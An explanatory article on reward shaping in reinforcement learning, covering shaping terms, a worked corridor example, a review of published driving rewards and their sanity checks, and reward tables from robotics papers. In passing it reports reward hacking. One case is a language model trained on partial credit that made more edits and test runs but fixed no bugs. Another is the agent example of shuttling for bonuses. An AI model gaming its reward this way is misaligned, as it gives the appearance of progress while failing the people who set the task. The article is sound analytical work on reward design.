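# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: how it is used and what it does to the stated objective

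## Base rewards, shaping terms and the objective they define

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The designer writes a rule for assigning reward, which is meant to represent what they want done. Reward shaping adds further rewards and penalties to that rule to make learning easier. For example, a chess program might earn a point for winning and a fraction of a point for each piece it takes. Some programs would never start learning without these additions. But the additions also change the rule that was supposed to express the goal, so a later reader may struggle to tell which parts state the goal and which were added to help the program learn.

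### States, actions, rewards and returns

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reduces every reinforcement learning problem to three signals. At each time step, the learner receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and chooses an *action*. It then receives a single number, the *reward*, along with the next state. A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. In one of the book's examples, an office robot collects empty soda cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

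The learner's aim is a high *return*, the sum of rewards over a whole episode (one game, one drive, one trip through a maze), and a high return can require passing up reward now. Many problems also use a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, the first reward counts in full, the second at 0.9 of its value and the third at 0.81. With γ at 0, only the first reward counts.

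Once the designer has fixed the reward and the discount, every policy has an expected return, and those returns rank the policies from best to worst. Small choices can change the ranking. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward does not favor speed. Giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step until it escapes makes faster escapes score higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimizer is only as good as the measure it optimizes.

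### Why designers add to the reward

Most tasks come with an obvious reward. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, calls it the natural reward and gives the examples of a win or loss in a game and profit in finance. Here it will be the *base reward*, the part that measures the outcomes wanted. A *shaping term* is a reward or penalty that the designer adds to guide learning, without wanting the thing it measures for its own sake. The learner receives the sum of the two, the *shaped reward*:

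shaped reward = base reward + shaping terms

Base rewards are often sparse, which makes them hard to learn from. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else, an agent that has never succeeded receives only zeros, so it cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers therefore tend to replace sparse rewards with dense ones, which give feedback at many steps.

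Sutton and Barto describe how Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola (2016) trained a simulated glider to climb on rising columns of warm air. The researchers first used the straightforward reward, which was the altitude gained, given at the end of each episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground. The glider did not learn. They then rewarded it every second according to the speed and acceleration of the upward wind it had just met, and learning settled after a few hundred episodes of two and a half simulated minutes each. Strictly speaking, they replaced the base reward rather than adding to it, a distinction that Bahrpeyma (2026) draws in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The goal was still to gain height, and the researchers continued to judge the glider by that measure.

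The same pressure exists in language model training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report of practical lessons from such training, describes an attempt to teach a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Training relied on differences in score within a group of attempts, so the model had nothing to learn from when every attempt scored zero. Partial credit for editing a file, running the tests or producing a set of changes restored those differences and let training continue. The model then produced more edits, test runs and changes, but still fixed no bugs. The report blames misaligned shaping rather than shaping in general, and adds that the real reward was out of this model's reach anyway. That seems a fair reading, since the added terms did supply a learning signal, but following it did not lead the model to repair programs.

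### The textbook rule

Both of the field's standard textbooks advise against this use of reward. Sutton and Barto write that the reward is for communicating to the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They say a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the center, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig give nearly the same rule for performance measures in general. They advise designing them around what one wants in the environment rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Their example is a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up. It can score very well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Awarding points for a clean floor instead avoids this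 problem.

A shaping term carries the designer's idea of how to do the task, which may be worse than what the learner would have found. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, object to shaping on this ground. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, cites "Move 37", the famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, as something that could emerge because the reward did not prescribe how to play. The survey adds that every extra shaping component gives the policy one more thing to exploit. Such exploitation, in which the policy scores well on the written reward while doing worse at what the designer intended, is called *reward hacking*.

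Sutton and Barto suggest putting prior knowledge into the learner's starting policy, or into its starting estimates of how much future reward each state will lead to, and leaving the reward unchanged. They also approve of shaping in an older sense, which they take from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work on animal training. The trainer starts with a reward that the learner can already earn and gradually changes it into the intended one, so the easy reward is not part of the final goal.

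Their rule is not absolute. They concede that a learner with limited time, computing power or information can sometimes get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. Animals, for example, cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods, but they evolved a liking for certain flavors, which works tolerably well, at least in the surroundings where it evolved. Booth and colleagues point out that the textbook also breaks its own rule by giving one of its agents a bonus for trying actions it has neglected, purely to make it explore. The rule is therefore best read as a default. A designer may have good reasons to depart from it, but should then tell readers which parts of the reward are departures.

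### Hints and second objectives

A reward can have many terms without being shaped. A base reward for driving, for example, needs several terms to cover what people want from a drive. For an automated taxi, Russell and Norvig list reaching the right destination, safety, comfort, low fuel use, short trips, obedience to traffic law and profit, and they note that some of these conflict and so require tradeoffs.

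Knox and colleagues offer a way to tell a shaping term from a part of the real objective. Suppose a reward penalizes both fuel use and collisions. The fuel penalty resembles a bad hint in that it discourages hard acceleration, which is occasionally needed to avoid a crash. But if the weights are right, the collision penalty is so much larger that the fuel penalty will hardly ever decide what the agent does. When it does, for example by favoring a slightly slower trip that burns less fuel, the owner would accept the trade, because giving up some of one real objective to gain more of another can raise overall utility.

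Suppose a designer adds a reward for staying near the center of the lane. Passengers generally care about lane position only because keeping to the center usually helps them arrive unhurt. When a cyclist wobbles ahead, moving over is better driving, but the car loses some of its lane-keeping reward by doing so. If the term is weighted heavily enough to keep the car in the center, the car earns a higher return by staying there, and everyone is worse off. Optimizing a shaping term can therefore lower overall utility, and no choice of weight makes the loss a sensible trade, because nobody wanted the car centered for its own sake.

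Sorting the terms can be hard in practice. Shi and Knox propose asking why each item on a designer's list matters, and repeating the question until the answers reach something fundamental. "Avoid traffic" becomes less time, "avoid tolls" becomes less cost, and "drive smoothly" becomes less discomfort for passengers. Asking why a car should keep to the lane center mostly leads to avoiding collisions, which marks the term as a hint. But it may also lead to traffic law, and Knox and colleagues list obeying the law among the things a driving reward should measure. A penalty on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is also hard to classify. It may measure discomfort, which passengers care about, but Shi and Knox also use peak acceleration or jerk as a measurable stand-in for collisions. The same penalty could be an objective, a proxy for an objective or a hint about driving style, depending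 on what the designer intended.

A term that a paper calls reward shaping may arguably be part of the objective. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) trains software to defend a simulated computer network and writes its reward as r = r(CAGE) + λ·r(align). The first part is the simulator's own reward. The second is a bonus of 1 whenever the chosen action improves the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important machines, and λ sets its weight. The paper calls this reward shaping, but network owners want confidentiality for its own sake, so the bonus is arguably a second objective. It measures that objective imperfectly because, like the points for dirt picked up, it rewards improvement rather than a good state of affairs.

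This is *separate shaping*: the designer states a base reward and defines and reports the additions apart from it, so that anyone can read or remove either. In *mixed shaping* everything goes into one function with nothing to mark which terms are the objective. An invented driving reward of this sort might read:

reward = progress − 0.1 × fuel − 10 × collision − 0.05 × distance from lane center

A reader can understand every term and still not know whether 0.05 reflects how much the designer values lane position or is only there to help the agent early in training. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between true and shaping reward is not always clear when nobody has stated the true objective. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox says that most problems in practice come with only one reward function, which is already shaped.

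### A corridor with a bonus

A small example shows how a reasonable shaping term can outweigh the base reward. Three cells, A, B and the goal G, are arranged in a row. The learner starts at A and moves one cell at a time. Reaching G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Under this base reward, the best policy is to walk straight to G, for a return of 0.9.

Suppose the designer, worried that the learner will dawdle, adds 0.3 for each entry to B, which is after all on the way. Going straight now earns 0.3 on the first step and 0.9 × 1 on the second, 1.2 in all. But the learner can also step back from B to A and enter B again. If it does so forever, it collects 0.3 on every second step:

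0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58

| Policy | Base return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Back to A once, then to G | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Between A and B forever | 0 | 1.58 |

The shaped reward reverses the order, and its best policy never finishes. Shuttling wins only when the bonus exceeds about 0.21, so a designer who chose 0.2 would have seen no harm. Without discounting, shuttling would win with any positive bonus, because its total reward would grow without limit.

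Giving the bonus only on the first visit to B stops the loop, but the bonus can still change which route is best. If a door also led from A to G in one step, the door would earn 1 under the base reward and the route through B would earn 0.9, but a single bonus of 0.3 would raise the route through B to 1.2. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed finishing, and that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action is best. Potential-based shaping, which subtracts reward for leaving a promising state as well as adding it for reaching one, provably avoids both problems under its standard assumptions.

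Whether the shuttling is a fault depends on what the rewards represent, which can't be determined from their values alone. If B is a loading bay and each visit delivers a parcel worth 0.3, the learner is right to go back and forth, and going straight to G would lose the value of further deliveries.

### Three questions about an objective

*Objective clarity* is how far a reward lets a reader answer three questions.

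Knox recommends rewards whose total has a clear meaning, so that a reader can tell what the agent is supposed to achieve. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the return is the negative of the time taken. If it is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. But a reward of 1 for each step toward the goal adds up to the number of such steps, which nobody set out to maximize.

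The best policy under a reward may not be the one intended. This is the case in the corridor with a bonus of 0.3, assuming that visits to B have no value in themselves. It can also happen when the reward has no shaping, as in the vacuum cleaner example.

Measuring success apart from the shaping requires a *task metric*, a measure for judging the trained policy that may differ from the reward it trained on. The glider's height gain was one such metric. Knox suggests plotting the base return and the shaped return side by side during training. In the corridor, the shaped return rose from 1.2 to 1.58 while the base return fell from 0.9 to zero, so a designer who watched only the shaped return might well conclude that training was going well.

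Keeping the shaping terms separate from the base reward makes it much clearer what the designer wants and makes the side-by-side plot possible, but it does not by itself make the reward correct. The learner receives only the sum, so the corridor's best policy is the same whether the 0.3 is in its own function or on the same line as the 1. A mixed reward can also be correct. In the original corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B would leave the best policy unchanged, even if nobody had written down what the bonus was for.

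## Shaping in published driving rewards

The best evidence on how often designers keep shaping separate from the base reward comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 published papers and developed eight "sanity checks" for finding faults in a reward, the first of which concerns shaping. They say that driving tempts designers to add shaping because much of a drive's value depends on how it ends.

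### How the reviewers chose and read the papers

Knox and colleagues collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues, 13 in all, and added six from respected venues that specialize in driving. The sample stops at about April 2021, when they posted the first version of their paper.

The reviewers often could not work out a paper's reward from the text alone. They therefore picked ten "focus papers", a choice they call arbitrary, and tried to reconstruct each reward completely, mostly by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten had fully described its reward, its discount factor, the conditions that end an episode and the length of a time step. These details can change what a reward favors. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per step adds up to 6 per minute if a step lasts one second, but 60 if it lasts a tenth of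 a second.

To judge shaping, the reviewers first asked whether any term rewarded a way of driving rather than an outcome. If one did, they asked whether the designers had followed a method known to be safe or had argued persuasively that their shaping was harmless. Here, "safe" means that the shaping is guaranteed not to harm learning. A common guarantee is *policy invariance*, which means that the shaping does not change the set of best policies.

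The first step takes judgment because designers decide what the objective in driving is, and few of them had said which terms were hints. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this and counted clear cases separately from arguable ones.

### What the designers rewarded

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Their rewards encouraged cars to:

- stay close to the center of the lane
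- pass other vehicles
- avoid changing lanes
- increase their distance from other vehicles
- keep out of the lane for oncoming traffic
- steer straight at all times

Most of this is reasonable advice for a learner driver, but it is sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. As with lane-keeping, an agent that pursues such a habit hard enough may give up safety or progress for it.

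Eight of the 13 clearly shaped rewards came from focus papers, which the reviewers had studied most closely. None of those eight papers explicitly separated its shaping from its base reward, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Only Toromanoff and colleagues and Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged using shaping.

Of the eight papers, only the one by Jaritz and colleagues discussed the harm that shaping did. They trained a car in a racing video game with a reward that encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track. They acknowledged that their cars fell short of the best possible driving, partly because a car trained this way "will always try to remain in the track center". A fast racing line usually cuts across the track to straighten the bends, so this shaping term worked against the purpose of the game. Their explanation lets readers tell that the car's preference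 for the center was a side effect of the reward.

These results cover only a few papers. If one driving paper in five separated its shaping, a random sample of eight would still include no such paper about one time in six. The sample also comes from a single field and is more than five years old. Mixed shaping was clearly common in driving research of that period, but these figures cannot give a reliable rate for reinforcement learning as a whole.

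### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second sanity check does not require the reviewer to decide which terms are shaping. The reviewer picks two scenarios that almost everyone would rank the same way, calculates the return for each, and checks that the preferred one scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the parked car to a certain crash.

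They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten focus papers. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return.

When a driving reward includes progress, a car that crashes can score higher than one that stays parked. Suppose a car earns 10 points for each kilometer of a 4-kilometer trip and loses 10 for a collision. A completed trip scores 40 and a parked car scores 0. A car that crashes halfway earns 20 for progress and loses 10 for the collision, so it scores 10.

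Because of this mistake, the car earns more by setting off than by staying put, even if it will crash every time. Completing the trip still earns the most, so crashing is not the best policy.

The reviewers calculated returns without discounting, which they say is generally considered correct for tasks that end, although nearly all the papers used discounting to help their algorithms learn. Discounting would worsen the problem in the example because the collision comes after the progress, so its penalty would be discounted more heavily than the rewards collected on the way.

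### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards passed this test, but a reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. The third check measures that tolerance. It offers a choice between staying parked and a gamble in which the car completes its trip with probability p and crashes halfway otherwise. The *indifference point* is the value of p at which both options have the same expected return:

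G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crashed)

Here G is the return. If the car's chance of completing the trip is higher than this p, the reward favors driving. If it is lower, the reward favors staying parked. Knox and colleagues converted p into a more familiar measure, the distance driven per collision:

kilometers per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half trip that ends in the crash.

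Suppose the designer of the invented reward notices the problem and raises the collision penalty from 10 to 30. A crash halfway now earns 20 − 30 = −10, which is properly below zero. Setting 0 = 40p − 10(1 − p) gives p = 0.2. The reward therefore favors driving as long as the car completes more than one trip in five, which works out at one collision every 3 kilometers. Larger penalties demand safer driving:

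| Collision penalty | Return for crashing halfway | Completed trips needed to justify driving | Kilometers per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | None | No minimum |
| 30 | −10 | 20% | 3 |
| 100 | −80 | 67% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | −999,980 | 99.996% | 100,000 |

Driving earns a net reward of zero when the progress reward collected between collisions equals the penalty for one collision. At 10 points per kilometer, a designer who wants 100,000 kilometers between collisions needs a penalty of a million points. Few people would choose a penalty that large if they only made sure it looked large next to the other reward terms.

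Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with estimates of how often American drivers have police-recorded collisions. One of their benchmarks was a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The most cautious, from a paper by Cai and colleagues, would still favor driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. The benchmark is rough, because they estimated it by multiplying the normal collision rate for that age group by 37, but no plausible correction would make up a 2,000-fold difference. They make an exception for Jaritz and colleagues' reward, because it was designed for a racing game, which shouldn't be held to the safety standards of a public road.

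A designer might argue that a small collision penalty is necessary in practice because an untrained car crashes constantly. Under a realistic penalty, the car would do best by never moving, so it would get no practice. In the example, a penalty of 30 makes driving worthwhile only for a car that can already average 3 kilometers between collisions, and a penalty of a million makes it not worthwhile for any untrained car.

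Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they point out that no fixed penalty solves it, because the penalty needed to discourage crashes rises as the car improves. They suggest starting with a better policy or using shaping openly and temporarily. For the second option, the designer would choose the true penalty first, then begin training with a smaller one and raise it step by step to the true value, so that the car ends up training on the base reward alone.

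### Faulty objectives with and without shaping

These two tests show that the objectives were faulty, but not that shaping caused the faults. The invented reward contains only terms for progress and collisions, both outcomes that people care about, and it fails because one weight is too small. Cai and colleagues' reward is not among the 15 that the reviewers classed as clearly or arguably shaped, yet an agent maximizing it would also accept an absurd level of risk.

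Shaping can contribute to such a fault. If a car collects a bonus for every meter it drives near the lane center, the bonuses it earns before a crash raise the return of a drive that ends in one. But eight of the ten focus rewards were shaped, so most of the failures were likely to come from shaped rewards even if shaping didn't cause them, and two unshaped rewards are too few for a useful comparison. Removing the shaping would have made these rewards easier to understand, but their designers would still have needed to correct the weights on the real objectives.

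### Telling a bad reward from a bad learner

A trained car may crash often because its learning algorithm failed to find the policy with the highest return, or because that policy involves crashing. More training or a better algorithm could help in the first case. In the second, it would probably make the car crash more reliably, so the designer needs to change the reward.

Comparing returns can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a car trained on the invented reward, with a collision penalty of 10, completes half of its 4-kilometer trips and crashes halfway through the others. Its average return is 25. A car that always arrived safely would earn 40, so the reward favors safe driving and training failed to find the better policy.

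Suppose the designer also subtracts 1 for each minute the car stands still, and an obstacle blocks the road halfway for 35 minutes. Waiting and then finishing the trip earns 40 − 35 = 5, while driving straight into the obstacle earns 20 − 10 = 10, so a car that has learned to maximize this reward will crash. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe the same failure, in which the penalties for waiting at a stationary obstacle can add up to more than the penalty for hitting it. They credit this point to Knox and colleagues.

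If a paper gives only the collision rate, both explanations remain possible. Only three of the eight focus papers with shaped rewards reported return. Most of the eight compared their policies by other measures, which can show how well a car drives but not whether its reward favored driving that way.

The three papers that reported return had not defined a base reward, so they could report return only for the whole mixture of rewards. If that return rose during training, the car might have been completing more trips or only keeping closer to the middle of the lane. Reporting the base return and the shaped return separately would distinguish these cases. Knox and colleagues add that researchers should, if possible, judge the trained policy mainly by its base return.

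### The other sanity checks

In the 2023 journal version of the review, a reward that fails any of the first five checks has a problem, while failing one of the last three is a warning to look more closely.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behavior with no assurance that the guidance is harmless | 13 of 19 clearly shaped; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
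| 2. Preference orderings | The reward ranks two outcomes differently from human consensus | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference points | The reward tolerates more risk than people would | All 9 accepted more risk than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | The trained policy misbehaves in a way that the reward encourages | No blatant cases; one subtle case, in Jaritz and colleagues' racing game |
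| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | All 10 focus rewards lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward to improve the learner's performance | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 focus papers |

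The result for missing attributes depends on Knox and colleagues' demanding assumption that a complete driving reward must cover progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. They call the exercise highly subjective. For example, one could argue that Cai and colleagues' penalties on acceleration and travel time roughly cover fuel use. Still, a reward with no term for comfort, or for anything that tracks it, does not discourage driving that throws passengers about.

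Redundant terms make a reward's weights hard to interpret. If a reward penalizes both collisions and repair costs, it counts the same damaged bumper twice. Dropping either term would leave something out, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The reviewers suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and repairs, then removing the repairs.

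Trial and error may explain why the reviewers found no cars driving in circles to collect progress rewards, a loophole well known from other tasks. All eight teams that described their process wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained a car on it and adjusted the weights or terms until they liked the result. A designer who works this way will notice a car driving in circles and change the reward, but may well miss a car that drives only a little worse than it could.

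The adjusted reward may also suit only the algorithm and length of training used to tune it, a problem that Booth and colleagues later studied with human participants. Knox and colleagues consider such tuning appropriate for shaping terms defined separately from the base reward, because those terms are part of the method for solving the task. They also accept changes to the base reward if the designer has learned something about what good driving is by watching the car. When a single reward mixes shaping with the base reward, neither a reader nor the designer can easily tell which kind of change a given adjustment was.

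### Driving rewards since 2021

No later review, in driving or any other field, appears to have repeated the count of shaped and separated rewards. The closest is *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), which covers around 100 papers that use CARLA, a popular open-source driving simulator. In its count of the kinds of reward terms, distance from the lane center was among the most common, along with collisions and speed. Knox and colleagues had used lane-centering as a leading example of shaping, so the practice seems to have continued. But the count does not show how many of those papers stated a base reward.

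Which terms count as shaping also depends on the reviewer. Abouelazm and colleagues divided the terms of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. They set aside terms meant only to help the model learn, and cited only four papers as having any. They counted a reward for overtaking as progress, distance from other vehicles as safety, and a penalty on large steering angles as comfort. Knox and colleagues had classed very similar terms as shaping.

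Both readings are defensible. A passenger may well dislike sharp steering, and a designer may also penalize it just to stop an untrained car from swerving. The number of shaped rewards in the literature is therefore uncertain, and a larger sample would not fix this, because often only the people who wrote a term know what it was for. Two groups of specialists disagreed about what designers wanted from the same sorts of terms, which is good evidence that mixed rewards are hard to interpret.

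Abouelazm and colleagues also recommend some terms that Knox and colleagues might well call hints. For safety, they suggest a penalty for each collision and a continuous penalty for risky driving. One way to measure the risk is time to collision, the time until two vehicles hit each other if neither changes course or speed. With the continuous penalty, the agent learns caution before any crash occurs, but it is also penalized for close encounters that end harmlessly.

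In other respects their findings resemble the older ones. Most of the papers they reviewed simply added the reward terms together, and many others used hand-tuned weights. Nine left out comfort. Some rewarded speed or distance traveled without checking the direction, so a car could earn progress rewards while driving away from its destination. They found only one method for validating a driving reward, the set of eight sanity checks. They consider even those hard to apply, because nobody can work through every situation in which a complex reward might encourage bad driving. They call for automated tests.

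The names used in a published reward may not show which terms are shaping. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) concerns a car whose rear tires lose their grip, so that it turns more sharply than it should. Its reward is the sum of four parts, for safe distance, progress, an "auxiliary" term and the end of the episode. Safe distance gets two thirds of the weight on the first three parts, and progress and the auxiliary term get a sixth each. The paper justifies its weights by the priorities of the task, which is more explanation than many designers offer. But a reader who relied on the names could take the auxiliary term for a hint, even though it is added to the same sum as the rest and has the same weight as progress. The heading over the whole reward is "Reward Function Shaping", so a reader could also take all four parts for shaping.

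Some researchers have become more wary of rewards with many terms. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) repeat the advice that rewards should measure outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. They warn that too many terms can send the learner conflicting signals and obscure the main objective. In their example, a car rewarded for staying near the lane center as well as for safety may follow a slow vehicle indefinitely, which keeps it centered and safe but is not what its designers intended. They still conclude that shaping works in practice and that designers should keep using it, while watching for side effects, until there is a better method.

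Li and colleagues also describe a simpler alternative called CaRL, which mainly rewards the car for completing the route. If the car breaks a rule, the system either ends the episode or multiplies the reward by a penalty factor, so there is no long list of bonuses and deductions to balance. They report that this reward made it easier to scale up training with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The result suggests that some of the hints in earlier driving rewards were unnecessary, although the usual argument for shaping is that a car needs many hints to learn at all.

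## Reward terms in robotics and games

Knox and colleagues often had to write to autonomous-driving researchers to find out what their reward functions contained. Many papers on walking robots instead print the whole reward as a table, with a formula and a weight for each term. The tables show how each behavior raises or lowers the robot's reward, but they are a less reliable guide to what the designers wanted, because the papers don't explain many of the terms.

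### A walking reward with 23 terms

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Shape Your Body*, trained a single policy to control up to 50 simulated walking robots, then used predictions of its return to search for better robot bodies. Each robot has to match a commanded velocity and turning rate. The reward has two terms for matching these commands, two "alive" bonuses for every step the episode continues, and 19 penalties that the paper calls regularization. This term usually refers to discouraging extreme solutions in machine learning, but it is also a common label in robotics for penalties on things like high torque and jerky movement.

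The velocity term is

T₁ = exp(−error² / 0.25)

with the error in meters per second. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0.37 for an error of 0.5. Its weight is 2, and a similar term for turning, T₂, has a weight of 1, so a robot that follows its commands perfectly earns 3 per step. Each alive bonus is worth 0.05. The penalties cover most of what the robot's body does:

| Part of the robot | Penalties | Examples |
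|---|---|---|
| Trunk | 5 | Bouncing, tilting, being at the wrong height |
| Joints | 7 | High torque, high power, nearing the limits of movement |
| Commands to the joints | 2 | Abrupt changes from one step to the next |
| Feet | 4 | Slipping, stepping too briefly, landing hard |
| Whole body | 1 | Hitting itself |

If P is the weighted sum of the 19 penalties, the reward is:

pre-reward = 2T₁ + T₂ + c × (0.05 − P)

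reward = max(pre-reward, 0) + 0.05c

Bohlinger and Peters also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, which scales the reward without changing the relative weights of its terms. The coefficient c starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the robots improve, so at first only the two tracking terms count, and by the end all 23 do. The tracking terms are the closest thing here to a base reward.

The weights then determine how much error in one term offsets error in another. Tilting the trunk by 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, reduces the reward by 10 × 0.3² = 0.9, the same amount as missing the commanded velocity by 0.39 meters per second. An owner who needed steady pictures from a camera on the robot's back might accept that trade, but it is not worth making if the tilt penalty is only a hint, like the reward for lane-keeping.

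### What clipping does to the penalties

The "max" in the formula clips the pre-reward at zero, so penalties cannot make it negative. Suppose c is 1 and a robot follows its commands perfectly. With penalties of 2, it receives a reward of 1.10. With penalties of 3.05, it receives only the 0.05 bonus, which is outside the clip. With penalties of 10, it still receives 0.05, whereas the unclipped formula would give −6.90.

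Clipping keeps each step's reward from going below zero, which removes an incentive for the robot to fall over. For much of training, an episode ends early if the robot's trunk drops too low, so without clipping, a robot that was losing reward at every step would do best to fall and stop the losses. The lowest allowed height decreases as c rises and reaches zero when c is 1. A fall then no longer ends the episode, so every policy collects the bonus outside the clip at every step, and the bonus no longer favors one policy over another.

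Clipping also leaves some bad behavior largely unpenalized. A robot that ignores its commands earns almost nothing from tracking, so penalties for flailing can barely lower its reward. Among robots that track well, clipping favors occasional violent motion over constant rough motion with the same average penalty. For example, two robots might each earn 3 per step for tracking, leaving aside the small bonuses. One moves roughly all the time and incurs a penalty of 3 per step. The other alternates between smooth steps with no penalty and violent steps with a penalty of 6. Over two steps, the rough robot earns 0 and the erratic one earns 3.

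Separating the shaping from the task requires more than the table of weights, because the reward the robot receives differs from the tracking rewards minus the penalties whenever the clip takes effect.

Bohlinger and Peters mainly report the return from all 23 reward terms. In an appendix, they also give the error in following the commanded velocity and note that a higher return does not always mean a lower error. For Golem, a six-legged robot, using predictions from the model trained on all 50 robots, one search method found bodies that raised the average return by 0.52 but increased the velocity error by 0.35 meters per second. Another left the return almost unchanged, at −0.04, and reduced the error by 0.30 meters per second. The choice of measure can therefore reverse a comparison, although the results varied too widely across the ten starting designs to establish which method is better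 at tracking.

### Five more reward tables

Other recent papers print rewards for quite different machines:

- a humanoid that runs, turns and hops on one leg, in *FORGE*, by Ghansah, An and colleagues (2026)
- a robotic hand that crawls on its fingertips, in *Fingers as Legs*, by Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026)
- seven walking robots on which Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, compared learning algorithms
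- a four-legged robot with an arm that can also use a leg to handle objects, in *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination*, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025)
- a four-legged robot with an arm that keeps working after a leg motor fails, in *FT-WBC*, by Zhong, Mai and colleagues (2026)

| Paper | Terms | Labels | Changes in weights during training | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
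| Bohlinger and Peters | 23 | Tracking, alive, regularization | Penalties grow from zero | Total return, with tracking error in an appendix |
| Ghansah and colleagues | 16 | Task, locomotion, gait shaping, regularization | None described | Speeds reached |
| Kazemipour and colleagues | 11 | Tracking, footprint, auxiliary lift and direction, with other penalties unlabeled | One term shrinks, another switches on | Speed and use of the fingers |
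| Sabatini and colleagues | 8 to 18, depending on the robot | None | None described | Total reward |
| Zhu and colleagues | 9 | Regularization, for part of the table | Penalties grow from zero | Tasks completed |
| Zhong and colleagues | 25 | Locomotion, manipulation, fault-oriented | Weights change between two stages | Survival, reach and tracking error |

These papers illustrate the forms shaping takes, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common those forms are in robotics. They probably also make the field look more open about rewards than it is, because the table could only include papers that report their reward.

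None of the six papers reports the return from its task terms alone. Four judge their robots mainly by separate task metrics, such as speed or completed tasks. As with the driving papers, these results don't show whether the reward itself favored good behavior.

### When labels separate the shaping

The humanoid's reward comes closest to keeping shaping separate. Ghansah and colleagues list two terms for following the commanded velocity and turning rate under "task", and describe tracking these commands as the controller's main goal. Anyone could plot the sum of those two terms separately from the rest.

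The task and regularization terms are only partly separated. The "regularization" group includes a penalty on the difference between the robot's motion and its command, which is largely what the task terms measure. Removing the group to recover the base reward would therefore also remove part of the task.

The "gait shaping" group includes a reward for swinging the arms, with a weight of 10, compared with 8 for turning at the commanded rate. The researchers first train a policy in a simplified simulation, where the arms have almost no effect on balance, and then train a full humanoid to imitate it. The paper explains that they included the reward because natural arm movements in the simplified robot helped the later training. The term is therefore largely a training aid, which readers couldn't tell from its formula or weight.

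Zhong and colleagues group reward terms by the job they relate to. Their locomotion group includes following the commanded speed, saving energy and placing the feet in prescribed positions. The first is an objective, the second is arguably another, and the third is a hint about technique, so the label does not separate the shaping from the task. The smaller "fault-oriented" group is more informative. It rewards the robot for moving a healthy leg inward to support the body when the opposite leg fails, and they call such terms "weak guidance".

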